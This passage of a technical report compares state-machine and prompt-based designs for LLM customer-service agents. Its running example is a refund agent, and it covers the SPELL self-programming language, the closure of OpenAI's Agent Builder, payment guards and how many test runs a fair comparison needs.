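Dennis and colleagues' orchestrator used model calls for routing and hid the rest of the procedure from the agent. Balaji and colleagues also hid the rest, but used code for routing. Kang and colleagues used a model to judge progress, but kept the full policy in the agent's prompt. So hiding the procedure and letting a model judge transitions can each be part of a successful design. The problem may come from combining them, since an agent sent to the wrong node then can't see the mistake.

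An experiment could test this by adding two versions to Dennis and colleagues' comparison, one with the full procedure in every prompt and one with guards in code. Nobody seems to have run it. For now, the comparison's result is good evidence against orchestrators that use model calls for routing and show the model one node at a time, but weak evidence against state machines in general.

Guards in code can fail as well. *StateGate* (2026) points out that a permitted transition doesn't prove that the agent has completed the step, because many frameworks accept the agent's own report, as Schabert and Peters's server did. The refund machine avoids this problem for its most important steps, since *approved* and *paid* come from tools.

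In all of these comparisons except Zhang and colleagues', one design was the researchers' own proposal, and it came out ahead on the measure they emphasised. This can happen without bad faith. Schabert and Peters, for example, corrected their procedures using logs from only the step-by-step design, partly on tasks they later used for the evaluation. (Schabert works at Amazon Web Services, whose platform ran the models.) A developer who tries both designs should spend similar effort on fixing each.

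### A model that writes its own control program

O'Connor goes further than a procedure in the prompt and removes the fixed loop around the model. In self-programmed execution, the model's output is a program. The computer runs it, and the model gets another turn only if the program calls the model again. The program also decides what the next prompt will contain:

$$\text{self-call}(\textit{prefix}) = \text{eval}(\text{complete}(\textit{prefix})).$$

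Here, *complete* has the model continue the text in the prefix, and *eval* runs the result.

O'Connor defines this freedom using the agentic machine from the first section. At an ordinary state, the model can't reach some next states whatever it replies. In the refund agent, for example, no reply in Identify leads directly to Refund. At a self-programmed state, the model can reach any state of the machine (or an exact copy of it) by writing the right program, whereas the refund table is meant to limit which states the model can reach.

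Each new program usually contains the previous one, so running it from the top would repeat old tool calls, and a refund agent could pay the same refund twice. O'Connor designed SPELL, a language in which only the last expression of a program can affect the outside world. Once the model adds a new expression after it, the old one becomes plain data.

Existing models could use SPELL without special training. On 80 command-line tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 40 with SPELL and 43 with Codex, at about half of Codex's cost. SPELL did much worse on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, scoring 42.1% against 63.2%. With SPELL, the models mostly wrote ordinary agent loops and removed old tool results from the context. When O'Connor asked GPT-5.4 to pass a sentence through a simple, fixed chain of model calls, it did so correctly in only 4 of 8 attempts.

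These results give a refund shop no reason to let the model write the control program. If the shop did let it, the protection would have to be in the payment tool. SPELL lets the developer choose which tools a program can use, so the developer could provide only a payment function that won't run without a recorded approval.

### The closure of Agent Builder

OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) presented Agent Builder, a visual canvas on which developers connected steps, branches and approvals by drag and drop. The announcement's example was a customer-service workflow with a separate agent for returns. OpenAI launched Agent Builder in the same year as the guide that criticised declarative graphs. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close the product, and its *Migrate from Agent Builder* confirms that the shutdown took place on November 30, 2026, as scheduled.

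OpenAI recommends replacing it either by continuing in code with the Agents SDK or by describing the workflow in words to create a Workspace Agent in ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that "workflows with strong determinism at their core" may not transfer faithfully to a Workspace Agent. It gives no reason for the closure in the announcement, the migration page or its list of discontinued features, so the closure isn't evidence that graphs work badly or that customers didn't want them.

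Keeping a procedure only in one company's product is risky. Developers who hadn't exported their code have to rebuild from notes. OpenAI advises them to write down what each branch should do, including when a tool fails or a user declines an action. A plain table like the refund agent's already contains this information, and developers can move it to any framework.

### How to decide

#### List the irreversible actions

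The refund agent has one action that is hard to undo, the payment. The payment tool should run only if the records show an approval for the same order and amount and no earlier payment. The developer needs this check with either design, because testing can't replace it. If the agent makes no unapproved payments in 200 test runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, since $0.985^{200} \approx 0.05$. At 10,000 refund requests a month, that would be 150 unapproved payments.

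Once the guard is in place, the choice between a state machine and a procedure in the prompt affects only mistakes that the shop can correct, such as asking for an order number twice. The shop can therefore decide by experiment.

#### Run both designs on the same tasks

Both designs should use the same model, tools, wording and payment guard. The tasks should include the problem cases from this report, such as a failed tool, missing information, a corrected order number and an impatient customer. A program should check the final records and the order of the important tool calls. A judge model, preferably from a different company than the agent's model, can score politeness.

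A prompt that has the model write down the status of each step is also worth testing. In Zhang and colleagues' project, Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded in 70% of runs when it kept a status list itself and in 55% when it received an accurate list from outside.

The number of runs matters a great deal. Take the failure rates for insurance, 17% and 5%. With $n$ independent runs per design, the standard error of the difference is

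$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{n} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}.$$

| Runs per design | Standard error | 95% interval for the 12-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 points | 6 to 18 points |
| 50 | 6.1 points | 0 to 24 points |

The prompt is clearly better with 200 runs per design, but with 50 the interval just reaches zero. Fifty runs can't produce failure rates of exactly 17% and 5%. The nearest results are 9 failures against 2 and 8 against 3, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives them p-values of about 0.05 and 0.20. Changing the outcome of one run in each design can be enough to change whether the result looks convincing. If the true rates are 17% and 5%, the difference will be significant about half the time with 50 runs per design and about 97% of the time with 200.

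Running 50 tasks four times each is less informative than running 200 different tasks, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Repeats are still useful for measuring reliability. GPT 5.4 without the tracker solved 38.4% of individual telecom attempts but only 19.3% of tasks on all four attempts.

#### Compare failures, cost and auditability

Some failures do more harm than others, so a single failure rate can mislead. An unnecessary handoff takes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while the shop may lose a customer over a wrongly refused refund. The developer should read the failed runs and count each kind of failure separately.

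Developers have to measure cost in their own tests, because the published results conflict. In Dennis and colleagues' experiment, LangGraph was 22% to 29% cheaper per conversation than the full prompt, but in Schabert and Peters's, sending steps one at a time cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as the full prompt. The comparison should also include how long each design takes to change, for example when the shop adds an event for disputed payments.

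To compare how easy the two designs are to audit, the developer can give a colleague ten logs from each and ask whether the eligibility check came before the payment and which order the check covered. A prompt-based agent can pass this test if the program records every tool call with its inputs and results. It will probably do worse on steps that happen only in conversation, such as telling the customer about a fee.

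If the prompt does as well as the machine on all three counts, the shop can keep the prompt and the payment guard. If most of the prompt's failures come from one step, such as handling corrected order numbers, the developer can control that step in code and leave the rest to the model. The shop should keep the test tasks and rerun them whenever it changes the model, since a stronger model may no longer need some of the states.
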